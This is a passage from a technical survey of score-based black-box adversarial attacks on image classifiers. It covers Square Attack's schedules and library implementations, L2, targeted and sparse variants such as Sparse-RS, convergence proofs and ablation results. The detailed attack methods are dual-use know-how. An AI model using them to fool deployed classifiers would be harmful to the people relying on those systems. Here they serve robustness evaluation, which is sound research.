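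All these tests used undefended networks, where the attack ends quickly. The schedule matters more on networks trained to resist attacks. Yatsura and colleagues compared the original schedule with AutoAttack's, which starts with *p* at 0.8 and keeps the halving points fixed when the query limit changes. They tested 16 robust CIFAR-10 networks with an epsilon of 8/255. After 500 queries, AutoAttack's schedule lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points more than the original did on every network. With 5,000 queries, the original schedule lowered it by 0.1 to 2.8 points more on every network.

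The difference was larger on ImageNet. With 500 queries and an epsilon of 4/255, the original schedule with *p* at 0.05 reduced a robust ResNet-50's accuracy to 59.8%, while AutoAttack's schedule reduced it to 54.6%. With 5,000 queries, the two results were within about half a percentage point of each other.

Square size may explain this. By the end of a 500-query run on a 224 by 224 image, the original schedule has shrunk its squares to 3 pixels wide, while AutoAttack's are still 71 pixels wide. Tiny squares are a poor use of queries when large ones can still make progress. However, the schedules differ in both the initial fraction and the halving points, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The halving points hardly affected the failure rate on the ordinary networks that Wang tested, but an evaluator with a small query budget and a robust network should choose the schedule carefully.

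The choice of random seed had little effect in these comparisons, although the attack proposes every change at random. Yatsura and colleagues ran each attack at least three times with different seeds and reported an uncertainty in robust accuracy of at most 0.3 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 networks. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 it was between 0.6 and 1.4 points, so the half-point gap after 5,000 queries may be due to chance. These are averages over 1,000 images, where good and bad luck mostly cancel, so a single image could still take far more queries with one seed than with another.

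### The paper and the public code

Torchattacks, a public library of attacks for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, includes an implementation of Square Attack. Its main loop follows the description above, with the same stripes, the same change of twice epsilon and the same clipping. Its defaults are quite different from the paper's ImageNet settings, and also from AutoAttack's, which a copy of AutoAttack's code on Hugging Face lists:

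| Setting | Paper, ImageNet | Torchattacks default | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fraction *p* | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Query limit | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Halving points move with the query limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| First square on a 224 by 224 image | 50 pixels | 200 pixels | 200 pixels |
| Last square | 3 pixels | 9 pixels | 18 pixels |

(The last squares for Torchattacks and AutoAttack assume the halving points in the Torchattacks code.) Someone who reports Torchattacks' default attack as "Square Attack" has therefore run neither the paper's ImageNet attack nor AutoAttack's version. Changing the one setting that moves the halving points gives Torchattacks the same schedule as AutoAttack.

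The library's schedule also has a ninth halving, at iteration 500. With *p* at 0.05 and 10,000 queries, squares shrink to 13 pixels at iteration 500 instead of 1,000, and end at 2 pixels instead of 3. Wang gives eight halving points when describing the method but treats a list of nine as the original in the experiments, so the extra one probably comes from the original code. It affects only images on which the attack has not succeeded within 500 queries, so it can hardly change a median.

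The pseudocode that Wang reprints accepts the first square if its loss is lower than the original image's, while Torchattacks requires a loss lower than the striped image's. In the four-by-four example, the pseudocode would accept a first square with a loss of 0.25 because the original image had 0.30, even though 0.25 is worse than the 0.22 already reached with the stripes. The Torchattacks rule is the sensible one, and a copy of Andriushchenko and colleagues' code on a programming blog also uses it.

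That copy also avoids a small number of queries that Torchattacks wastes. Late in a run, a small square often lands in an area where all the values of each colour already have the same sign. In one in eight of these cases, the three new signs match the old ones, so the proposal changes nothing. The copied code redraws the signs until at least one value changes, but Torchattacks sends the unchanged image to the classifier, using up a query.

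Both pieces of code make the same harmless off-by-one error when choosing a square's position. They leave out the last possible position in each direction, so no square ever reaches the bottom row or the right-hand column, and those pixels keep their initial stripes throughout the attack.

Torchattacks also saves computation by using the same square and the same signs for every image in a batch. Each image still accepts or rejects the square based on its own loss, so this doesn't make the attack weaker on average. But because the images share random draws, results may vary more from seed to seed than with separate draws. The copied code draws a new square for each image.

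Finally, the library accepts any proposal that makes the classifier wrong, even if the loss hasn't fallen. This makes no difference with the margin loss, because a proposal can't turn a positive margin negative without lowering it. It matters only with the library's other option, the cross-entropy loss, where a proposal can push a wrong class past the correct one while also raising the correct class's probability. For example, if the correct class rises from 0.40 to 0.42 and "fox" rises from 0.35 to 0.45, the attack has succeeded even though the cross-entropy loss has moved in the wrong direction.

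## Square Attack for L2 limits, chosen target classes and sparse changes

An L-infinity limit applies to each value in the image separately, so the attacker can change one square without touching the rest. An L2 limit instead caps the sum of the squared changes across the whole image at epsilon squared. Once the perturbation reaches that cap, the attacker can increase the changes in one area only by reducing them in another. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore designed a separate way to propose changes under L2 limits. The attacker still uses one query per proposal and keeps the proposal if the margin loss falls.

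### Moving the budget between two windows

Each proposal changes two windows of *h* by *h* pixels at random positions, adding perturbation to the first and setting the perturbation in the second to zero.

1. Compute the unused budget *u*, which is epsilon squared minus the squared norm of the current perturbation.
2. For each colour, add up the squared changes in the two windows, counting any overlap once, and add a third of *u*. The first window may now spend this total.
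3. Scale the first window's current pattern to length 1. Add or subtract a fixed shape, also of length 1, with one random sign per colour.
4. Restore the original image in the second window. Scale the new pattern in the first window so that it spends exactly the total from step 2.
5. Clip all values to the range from 0 to 1 and query.

The unused budget comes from clipping. If a value of 0.95 should rise by 0.2, clipping stops it at 1.00, and its squared change drops from 0.04 to 0.0025. Step 1 recovers the unused 0.0375 at the next iteration.

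Suppose epsilon is 5 and the image is grey, so there is only one colour and the first window can have all of *u*. The squared norms might move like this:

| | First window | Second window | Rest of image | Unused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 3 | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| After, before clipping | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 25 |

The norm in the first window rises from 1 to √5, or about 2.24, while the norm of the whole perturbation is exactly 5.

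The proof that this always works is the same bookkeeping. Let $\nu$ be the old perturbation, *W* the two windows together and *c* the number of colours. The step doesn't change anything outside *W*, so

$$\|\nu_{\text{new}}\|_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{c}\Big(\|\nu_{W,i}\|_2^2 + \frac{u}{c}\Big) + \|\nu_{\text{outside}}\|_2^2 = \|\nu\|_2^2 + u = \epsilon^2$$

Clipping afterwards can only bring values closer to the original image, so the final norm is at most epsilon.

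When SimBA with projection adds a new step, it shrinks all the earlier ones slightly to stay within the L2 limit. Square Attack makes room by completely erasing the perturbation in one window, which also lets the attacker remove early mistakes. The drawback is that the attacker has to accept or reject the addition and the erasure together.

### A shape with two centres

White-box attacks under an L2 limit tend to produce perturbations with large changes at some pixels and small ones elsewhere. The fixed shape in step 3 imitates this. It divides the window into two halves, side by side or one above the other, with a positive peak in one and a negative peak in the other. At a distance of *j* pixels from a peak, counting the larger of the row and column distances, its size before scaling is

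$$\sum_{i=j+1}^{n+1} \frac{1}{i^2}, \qquad n = \lfloor h/2 \rfloor$$

In a window 8 pixels wide, this gives 1.46 at the peak, then 0.46, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.04 at distances of one to four pixels. The two peaks, out of the window's 64 pixels, account for about 48% of its squared norm.

The attack starts from a 5 by 5 grid of such shapes, scaled to norm epsilon. The first windows cover 10% of the pixels, so they are 71 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image. They then shrink, but never below 3 pixels. Starting fractions between 5% and 40% gave similar results.

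Andriushchenko and colleagues tested variants of the design on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images and an L2 limit of 5:

| Shape | Starting perturbation | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random sign for every value | Grid of the same shape | 3.3% | 1,050 | 324 |
| One centre | Grid of the same shape | 0.7% | 650 | 171 |
| Two centres | Gaussian noise | 0.4% | 696 | 189 |
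| Two centres | Random sign for every value | 0.8% | 660 | 187 |
| Two centres | Vertical stripes | 0.8% | 655 | 186 |
| Two centres (final design) | Grid of the same shape | 0.7% | 616 | 170 |

Random signs clearly weakened the attack, raising the average from 616 to 1,050 queries even though that average excludes the extra images on which the attack failed. The first row also uses a different starting perturbation, but the other rows suggest that this matters much less than the signs.

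The case for two centres over one is weak. Ten runs of the final design with different random seeds averaged 638 queries, with a standard deviation of 12. The 616 in the table was therefore a rather lucky run, and the 650 for a single centre is within the normal range of those ten runs.

### Aiming at a chosen class

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the targeted form of the margin loss made their attack inefficient, particularly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They suspect that the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps changing, so that later changes to the image cancel earlier ones.

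An untargeted attack doesn't have this problem, because any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, every other class has to fall below the target, but the margin loss registers only the highest of them. Suppose the target is "dog" and the classifier returns raw scores, which a network computes before turning them into probabilities:

| Image | Dog | Cat | Fox | Wolf | Margin loss | Cross-entropy |
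|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.02 |
| After first change | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 3.76 |
| After second change | 2.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.85 |

The second change undoes most of the progress against "cat", but the margin loss still improves because "fox" had the highest score. An attacker using the margin loss therefore keeps the change, while one using cross-entropy rejects it because that loss gets worse.

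Square Attack therefore minimises the cross-entropy loss for the target class *t*, which is minus the logarithm of its probability:

$$L = -f_t(x) + \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

where *K* is the number of classes. All the scores count, and the highest ones count most. Andriushchenko and colleagues give no query counts for the margin loss in this setting, so it is unclear how much the replacement saves.

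Targeted attacks also start with smaller squares, covering 1% of the pixels under an L-infinity limit and 2% under an L2 limit. The L-infinity version reached every target on Inception v3. The L2 version failed on 33.5% of 200 images even with up to 60,000 queries, a higher failure rate than Bandits or SimBA-DCT had.

### Sparse-RS: choosing a few pixels

An attacker with an L0 limit may change only *k* pixels, but by any amount. Random search suits this limit because the attacker can restrict proposals to allowed images. PGD is harder to apply because the attacker must convert each gradient step into a choice of *k* pixels. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a family of attacks based on random search.

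The L0 version starts by changing each of *k* random pixels to a random extreme colour, in which red, green and blue are each 0 or 1. At each iteration, the attacker restores some of the changed pixels to their original colours and changes the same number of new pixels to random extreme colours. The attacker keeps the swap if it lowers the loss, which is the margin loss for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones.

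The swaps shrink over time, like the squares in Square Attack. With 150 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries, the attacker starts by swapping about 22 pixels at a time, then 11 after 50 iterations and 2 after 8,000. When Croce and colleagues kept the number of swapped pixels constant, small swaps had a much higher median query count and very large ones succeeded less often.

They attacked two ImageNet networks on the correctly classified images among 500. Failed attacks count as 10,000 queries in these averages:

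| Pixels changed | Network | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | VGG-16 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| 50 | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| 150 | VGG-16 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| 150 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 359 | 49 |

Fifty pixels are 0.1% of the image. With the same limits, an L0 version of PGD that used estimated gradients succeeded on 49.1% of images against VGG-16 and 38.0% against ResNet-50.

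Sparse-RS beat the white-box attacks of the time. With a limit of 50 changed pixels, it reduced robust accuracy to 1.8% on VGG-16 and 4.2% on ResNet-50, while PGD with true gradients reduced it to 13.0% and 18.8%. The advantage was smaller when the limit applied to individual colour values instead of whole pixels. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with a limit of 150 such values, a white-box method did better than Sparse-RS, succeeding on 94.2% of images compared with 80.0%.

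### Why an approximate answer is cheap

Croce and colleagues also analysed a simplified case, a linear classifier whose inputs are all 0 or 1. The attacker may flip *k* of *d* inputs and swaps one at a time. Instead of the best *k* inputs, the attacker settles for any *k* of the best *m*. If *i* of the current inputs are already among the best *m*, a random swap adds another with probability

$$\frac{k-i}{k} \cdot \frac{m-i}{d-k}$$

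The first factor is the chance of removing a poor input and the second is the chance of adding a good one. Summing the expected waiting times, starting from no good inputs at all, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{queries}] = (d-k)\,k \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{1}{(k-i)(m-i)}$$

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. With *k* = 150, random search takes about 8,400 queries on average to find 150 values among the best 10%, far fewer than the roughly 150,000 needed to test every value once. Finding exactly the best 150 would take about 37 million, so random search is a very inefficient way to find the exact optimum. The formula applies to a neural network only in a small neighbourhood where the network is nearly linear, and extreme colour changes can easily fall outside it.

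### Patches and frames

Sparse-RS can also confine its changes to a small square patch or to a frame along the image's edge. For a patch, the attacker must choose its contents and position. The attack repaints a small square inside the patch in four of every five iterations and moves the whole patch in the fifth. The moves can cross most of the image at first and shrink to nothing by the end.

For a frame, the position is fixed, but Square Attack's squares fit badly into a strip 2 pixels wide. Croce and colleagues let larger squares overlap the frame and repaint only the part inside it. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries, including versions that use Square Attack or SignHunter to choose the contents:

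| Attack | Patch, VGG-16 | Patch, ResNet-50 | Frame, VGG-16 | Frame, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS, own proposal | 87.8% | 79.5% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| With Square Attack | 85.6% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 80.7% |
| With SignHunter | 82.6% | 75.3% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| White-box | 98.3% | 82.2% | 100% | 100% |

The new proposal hardly improved on Square Attack for patches of 20 by 20 pixels, but it added more than 12 percentage points on frames. White-box attacks still did better in both settings. Once the region is fixed, its colours can vary continuously, so gradients become useful again.

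Croce and colleagues also made universal patches, which are meant to make a model assign any image to a chosen class, wherever the patch is placed. The attacker minimises the total loss over 30 training images and regularly replaces them. After 100,000 iterations, or three million queries, a 50 by 50 patch worked on 70.8% of new images for VGG-16 but only 30.4% for ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, the success rate ranged from 92.5% for the target "digital clock" to zero for "colobus", a monkey.

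### Later sparse attacks

Sparse-RS chooses its swaps at random. *BRUSLEATTACK* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) uses the results of earlier queries to choose better ones. The attacker draws a random image of extreme colours once and then only has to choose which pixels to copy from it. The attacker records how often each pixel has been in use and how often removing it failed to lower the loss. Pixels that proved hard to remove are more likely to stay. New pixels are more likely to come from places where the random image differs strongly from the original.

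With 5,000 queries and 20 changed pixels, BruSLeAttack reduced an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet images it had originally classified correctly to 24.0%, compared with 33.6% for Sparse-RS. With 100 pixels, accuracy fell to 1.0% under BruSLeAttack and 4.6% under Sparse-RS. The gap was much smaller on a network trained to resist L-infinity attacks, where accuracy with 100 pixels was 11.8% under BruSLeAttack and 12.2% under Sparse-RS, a difference of two images out of 500. In July 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues still called BruSLeAttack the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks.

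*Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes other attacks that rearrange existing pixels or use reinforcement learning. *RLGPA* (2026) also lists SA-MOO, which optimises the number of changed pixels and the size of the changes together. *STROKE* (2026) still uses the patch version of Sparse-RS as a baseline. One of its comparisons takes the baseline figures from an earlier paper, so only the comparison that reran the attacks under the same conditions is fair.

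White-box attacks have also improved. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, give every pixel a continuous importance score, adjust the scores by gradient steps and change the pixels with the highest ones. They compared this attack with a retuned Sparse-RS on CIFAR-10, with 20 changed pixels. These are the robust accuracies for one network from each kind of training:

| The network trained to resist | Sparse-RS | Better of two Sparse-PGD versions |
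|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attacks | 6.1% | 9.0% |
| L2 attacks | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| L1 attacks (limit on the sum of absolute changes) | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| Sparse-PGD itself | 36.2% | 75.3% |

Attacks that use true gradients are now stronger on some networks, so Sparse-RS no longer beats every white-box method. But for the network in the last row, an evaluator who ran only Sparse-PGD would report more than twice the robustness measured with Sparse-RS. Zhong and Liu therefore combine the two in Sparse-AutoAttack, which runs both versions of Sparse-PGD first and then Sparse-RS on the remaining images.

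## Why square updates of one sign work

In the L-infinity version of Square Attack, every proposal changes one square patch and uses one sign for each colour channel within it. A random search over corners could instead change the same number of pixels scattered across the image, each with its own random signs. On ResNet-50, that alternative takes 401 queries on average, compared with 73 for Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues justify their design with a convergence theorem and two arguments about the patch. The theorem covers only a slower variant of the attack, but its proof shows which property of a proposal matters.

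### The convergence theorem

Let *g* be the loss as a function of the image, and let $\delta_t$ be the change that the attacker proposes at step *t*. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The loss is smooth. Between any two images, its gradient changes by at most *M* times the distance between them.
- The proposals average to zero.
- Their average squared length is at most $C\gamma_t^2$, where $\gamma_t$ is the step size.
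- For every direction *v*, $\mathbb{E}|\langle \delta_t, v\rangle| \ge \tilde{C}\gamma_t\|v\|_2$.

The inner product $\langle \delta, v\rangle$ multiplies two lists of numbers value by value and adds up the results. Its absolute value measures how far the proposal and the direction overlap, so under the last assumption there is no direction that the proposals always miss. With *T* steps of size $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$, the result is

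$$\min_{0\le t\le T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2 \le \frac{2}{\gamma\tilde{C}\sqrt{T}}\Big(g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1})+\frac{\gamma^2 C M}{2}\Big)$$

If the loss has a lower limit, the bracket stays bounded and the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The gradient is therefore close to zero at some step of a long enough run.

The proof starts from smoothness, which limits how far the loss can depart from a straight-line prediction:

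$$g(x+\delta) \le g(x) + \langle\nabla g(x),\delta\rangle + \frac{M}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

Call the last two terms *a*. The attacker keeps the better of the old and new images, so the loss changes by at most min(0, *a*), which equals (*a* − |*a*|)/2. This is where the absolute value comes from. Since |*a*| is at least $|\langle\nabla g,\delta\rangle|$ minus the curvature term,

$$g(x_{t+1}) \le g(x_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\langle\nabla g,\delta\rangle - \tfrac{1}{2}|\langle\nabla g,\delta\rangle| + \frac{M}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

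The term without the absolute value averages to zero because the proposals do. That leaves a gain of half the overlap, minus a penalty for curvature. Suppose the inner product is equally likely to be 4 or −4 and curvature is negligible. The attacker keeps the half of the proposals that lower the loss by 4 and discards the half that would raise it by 4. The loss therefore falls by 2 on average, which is half the inner product's absolute value.

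By the overlap assumption, this gain is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\tilde{C}\gamma_t$ times the length of the gradient. If the gradient stayed large, the loss would eventually fall below its lower limit. Summing the gains over the steps gives the bound.

*Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization* (Bergou, Gorbunov and Richtárik, 2019) had used the same overlap condition for a method that queries both *x* + *αs* and *x* − *αs* and keeps the best of the three points. One of the two signs always points downhill, so the absolute inner product appears directly, without the factor of one half. But each round takes two queries, so the first-order gain per query is the same.

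The three-point analysis doesn't apply to SimBA, even though SimBA also tries both signs of a direction and the analysis allows directions from an orthonormal basis. The reason is that SimBA never draws a direction twice, so every proposal after the first is orthogonal to the first direction.

### A checkerboard that no square can detect

Square Attack's proposals break the overlap condition too. Take squares of 2 by 2 pixels and a direction *v* that alternates between +1 and −1 like the fields of a chessboard:

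$$v_{k,l} = (-1)^{k+l}$$

Wherever the square lands, it covers two fields of each sign. All its values of a colour move together, so their contributions cancel and the inner product is exactly zero. (The exponent in Andriushchenko and colleagues' paper is *kl*, which must be a misprint, since each 2 by 2 square would then contain three plus signs and one minus.)

The checkerboard sums to zero over every square with an even side. Repeating columns of +1, −1 and 0 do the same for squares of side 3, and adding columns of zeros to each repeat extends this to any larger side. So for every fixed size above one pixel, some direction is orthogonal to all the proposals.

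The theorem's conclusion is false for 2 by 2 squares of one sign, at least without the limits on the image. A counterexample is the smooth loss $g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\langle v,x\rangle - 1)^2$, where *v* is the checkerboard and the search starts at zero. The loss there is ½ and its gradient is −*v*, which is far from zero. Adding a 2 by 2 square of one sign never changes $\langle v,x\rangle$, so the loss and its gradient stay the same.

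Other methods can also need conditions of this kind. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Non-convergence Analysis of Probabilistic Direct Search*, studied a method that tries a few random directions in each round, lengthens its step after a success and shortens it after a failure. If the directions point downhill too rarely, the method has a positive probability of never reaching a minimum, even on a convex function. They ran it 10,000 times on $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ from a distance of 10, with two directions per round, and in many runs even the best point was far from the minimum. The known convergence proof required more than 2.14 directions per round at those settings. The failure there comes from steps that shrink too fast, rather than from a direction that the search can't detect.

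Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore prove convergence for a variant in which every value in the square gets its own random sign. Independent signs can't cancel in every draw. For a 2 by 2 square of one colour and the checkerboard, the four contributions add up to 1.5 in absolute value on average, which makes the overlap 3 epsilon instead of zero. For a general direction, the Khintchine inequality, a lower bound on the average size of a sum with random signs, gives

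$$\mathbb{E}|\langle\delta,v\rangle| \ge \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon h^2}{w^2}\|v\|_2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\delta\|_2^2 = 4c\,\epsilon^2h^2$$

where *h* is the side of the square, *w* the width of the image and *c* the number of colours. In this variant, a square that runs off one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge, so the squares cover every pixel equally often, unlike those of the real attack.

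The variant of Square Attack that the theorem covers took 153 queries on average against ResNet-50, about twice as many as Square Attack itself, so the theorem doesn't explain why single-sign squares are fast.

### Limits, kinks and step sizes

Even the variant with independent signs satisfies the theorem's conditions only if clipping is ignored. In the theorem, the image can move anywhere in space, but the attacker has to clip every proposal to the permitted box. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave out the clipping because nonconvex problems with constraints are much harder to analyse.

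Clipping changes the proposals themselves. A value that is already epsilon above its original level can't go higher, so its real change is either zero or −2 epsilon. That averages −epsilon, not zero, and the term that vanished from the proof comes back. (Clipping can also help. If a 2 by 2 square with a plus overlaps an earlier plus at one pixel and the other three pixels were down, only those three change, and three fields of a checkerboard don't cancel.)

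The smoothness assumption holds for networks with activation functions such as softplus, swish or ELU. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink at zero. The margin loss would have kinks even with a smooth network, because it contains the highest score among the wrong classes, and its gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring one.

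The theorem also uses step sizes that shrink to zero as the run gets longer, but in the attack a value at one end of its range can only jump to the other end, a distance of 2 epsilon. Shrinking the squares shortens the whole step, but never below the length of a single flip. With an epsilon of 0.05, changing every value in a 50 by 50 colour square has an L2 length of 8.7, compared with 0.5 for a 3 by 3 square and 0.1 for a single flip. If the step size stays fixed at $\gamma$, the same proof gives a bound with an extra term, $MC\gamma/\tilde{C}$, that remains however long the attack runs.

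Finally, convergence in the theorem's sense doesn't guarantee a wrong label, because the search could settle at a point where the gradient is zero and the margin is still positive. But most attacks on undefended networks succeed within a few dozen queries, long before the gradient would be expected to vanish.

### Later convergence proofs

Other work extends the theory of random search, but mostly for proposals that can point in any direction. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (Glasmachers, 2017) had already addressed one of the gaps. The (1+1) strategy is a random search with a self-adjusting step size that uses only comparisons between two points, and the analysis covers discontinuous functions. It also distinguishes cases where convergence is certain from cases where the search can stop too early.

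Lucchi, Orvieto and Solomou (2021), in *On the Second-order Convergence Properties of Random Search Methods*, showed that random search can get past saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. In the worst case, however, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $d$. Near a saddle with a single downhill direction, the chance that a random step reduces the loss much is at most of the order of $2^{-d}\sqrt{d}$. They address this by using extra queries to find the downhill direction, and the number of queries this takes grows only linearly with $d$.

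Palmieri, Rinaldi and Shashaani (2026) prove in *Extrapolation-based Direct Search for Nonsmooth Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization* that a method that also searches along each promising direction converges for functions with kinks. Their bound on the number of points to test contains the factor $\varepsilon^{1-n}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and *n* is the number of dimensions. With a tolerance of 0.1 and only 192 dimensions, that factor is $10^{191}$.

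Restricting the search to corners doesn't avoid such worst cases. *The Sharp Power Law of Local Search on Expanders* (2023) shows that, for some functions on corners described by *n* signs, any randomised method needs at least on the order of $2^{n/2}/n$ queries to find a corner that no single flip improves. For the 192 blocks on the parsimonious attack's coarsest grid, this is about $4 \times 10^{26}$ queries. That attack often succeeds in a few hundred, so classifiers must have structure that makes them far easier to search than the worst possible function.

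*Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) includes a result for the three-point method on smooth functions whose curvature, summed over all directions, is limited. With a probability of more than two thirds, the method returns a point with a small gradient, and the number of queries grows with this sum instead of directly with the number of dimensions. If a classifier's loss curves strongly in only a few directions, random search may therefore need far fewer queries than the size of the image suggests. However, the result is for random directions in unconstrained space, not squares in a box.

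Gradient estimation also lacks a complete theory here. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) proves that NES converges on smooth functions, but only in the limit of infinitely many samples per step.

### One sign for the whole square

The useful part of the theorem is that each query yields a gain of half the proposal's overlap with the gradient. A good proposal has a large overlap for its length, and Andriushchenko and colleagues compare single-sign and independent-sign squares by this measure.

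They suppose that the gradient keeps one sign within each block of *h* by *h* pixels and that the proposed square lands exactly on a block. With a single sign, all the contributions add up, and the average overlap is

$$\mathbb{E}|\langle\delta^{\text{single}},v\rangle| = \frac{2\epsilon h^2}{w^2}\|v\|_1$$

Here $\|v\|_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. With independent signs, most contributions cancel, and the overlap scales with the L2 norm instead. The L1 norm is never smaller than the L2 norm, and for *n* values of equal size it is $\sqrt{n}$ times as large.

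In a block 50 pixels square in one colour channel, with an epsilon of 0.05 and every slope equal to 1, a single sign moves all 2,500 values by 0.1 in the same direction, so the overlap is 250. With independent signs, the sum of 2,500 random pluses and minuses has an average absolute value of about 40, so the overlap is only about 4. Both proposals have an L2 length of 5, so the curvature penalty in the proof is the same for each.

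Real gradients don't keep one sign over 2,500 pixels. The advantage survives a good deal of disorder, however:

| Slopes in the block | Overlap with one sign | Overlap with independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| All point the same way | 250 | 4 |
| 75% one way, 25% the other | 125 | 4 |
| 60% one way, 40% the other | 50 | 4 |
| 51% one way, 49% the other | 5 | 4 |
| Checkerboard | 0 | 4 |

The single sign breaks even with a majority of 50.8%, so it loses only when the slopes are almost perfectly balanced, as on the checkerboard.

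Neighbouring slopes tend to be similar, as Ilyas and colleagues confirmed by comparing true gradients with tile-averaged versions on 5,000 ImageNet images. *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also found substantial correlation between nearby pixels and included it in a statistical model of the gradient. This similarity doesn't guarantee that a clear majority of slopes share a sign across a square 50 pixels wide, but the assumption becomes safer as the attack repeatedly halves the squares.

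By the same measure, placing several squares at once, as Wang tried, is less efficient than placing one. If two squares in one colour each have an overlap of 10 with the gradient and their signs are random and independent, their combined overlap has size 20 half the time and 0 the other half. The average is still 10, but the squared length of the proposal has doubled.

### Why a square and not another shape

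A convolutional network first slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. If an attacker changes some pixels by at most epsilon, the output at a position changes by at most epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of the weights over those pixels. This limit is highest where the whole filter lies over changed pixels.

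An attacker who may change a fixed number of pixels and doesn't know the weights would therefore like to cover as many complete filter positions as possible. A rectangle of *a* by *b* pixels holds (*a* − *s* + 1)(*b* − *s* + 1) positions of an *s* by *s* filter. For 36 pixels and 3 by 3 filters:

| Shape | Complete filter positions |
|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 4 by 9 | 2 × 7 = 14 |
| 3 by 12 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
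| 2 by 18 | 0 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that no other shape made of whole pixels does better than the square. If the number of pixels isn't a perfect square, the best shape is nearly square, with the leftover pixels in a row along one side. With 40 pixels, the best shape is a 6 by 6 square plus a row of four, which adds two positions for a total of 18.

The argument for squares over scattered pixels is strong. If an attacker changes a random 5% of the pixels, the chance that all nine under a given 3 by 3 filter change is about two in a trillion. The argument for squares over rectangles is weaker, especially for large patches. A 3 by 3 filter fits inside a 50 by 50 square at 2,304 positions and inside a 25 by 100 rectangle of equal area at 2,254, only 2% fewer. For a 7 by 7 filter, the size in ResNet-50's first layer, the rectangle has 8% fewer positions.

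Counting filter positions also gives only an upper limit on the change in output, which a filter reaches when the signs of the pixel changes match the signs of its weights. A 3 by 3 filter that detects vertical edges might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Inside a patch that rises uniformly, the two sides cancel, so the filter's output changes only at the patch's left and right borders. A filter that averages its nine pixels responds fully everywhere inside the patch. Counting filter positions is thus a reason to keep the changed pixels together, but not to give them the same sign.

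### What the ablation shows

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the design by changing one part of it at a time, which machine-learning researchers call an ablation. They attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with an epsilon of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. Every version succeeded on every image, so the averages all cover the same images:

| Changed pixels | Random signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
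|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per value | Random signs | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One in total | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random signs | 91 | 26 |
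| Square | One per colour | Random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Square | One per colour | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square (final design) | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Ten runs of the final design with different random seeds averaged 72 queries, with a standard deviation of 2. So even the gap between 73 and 83 queries is unlikely to be due to chance.

Giving all the changed pixels the same sign within each colour channel cuts the average number of queries by 15% when the pixels are scattered, from 401 to 339, and by 52% when they form a square, from 153 to 73. The overlap argument predicts this difference, because a shared sign should help most among pixels with similar slopes. The number of steps in the theorem falls with the square of the overlap, so the 63-fold advantage on a perfectly constant block would mean nearly 4,000 times fewer steps, but the measured saving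 is about twofold. The saving is smaller because real gradients are less uniform than the ideal block, and a large square moves the image too far for a linear prediction to hold.

Each colour channel seems to need its own sign. Making all three channels share one sign raises the average number of queries from 73 to 129, almost as many as with a random sign for every value. With a shared sign, a square can only get lighter or darker, which apparently rules out changes of hue that would mislead the classifier more.

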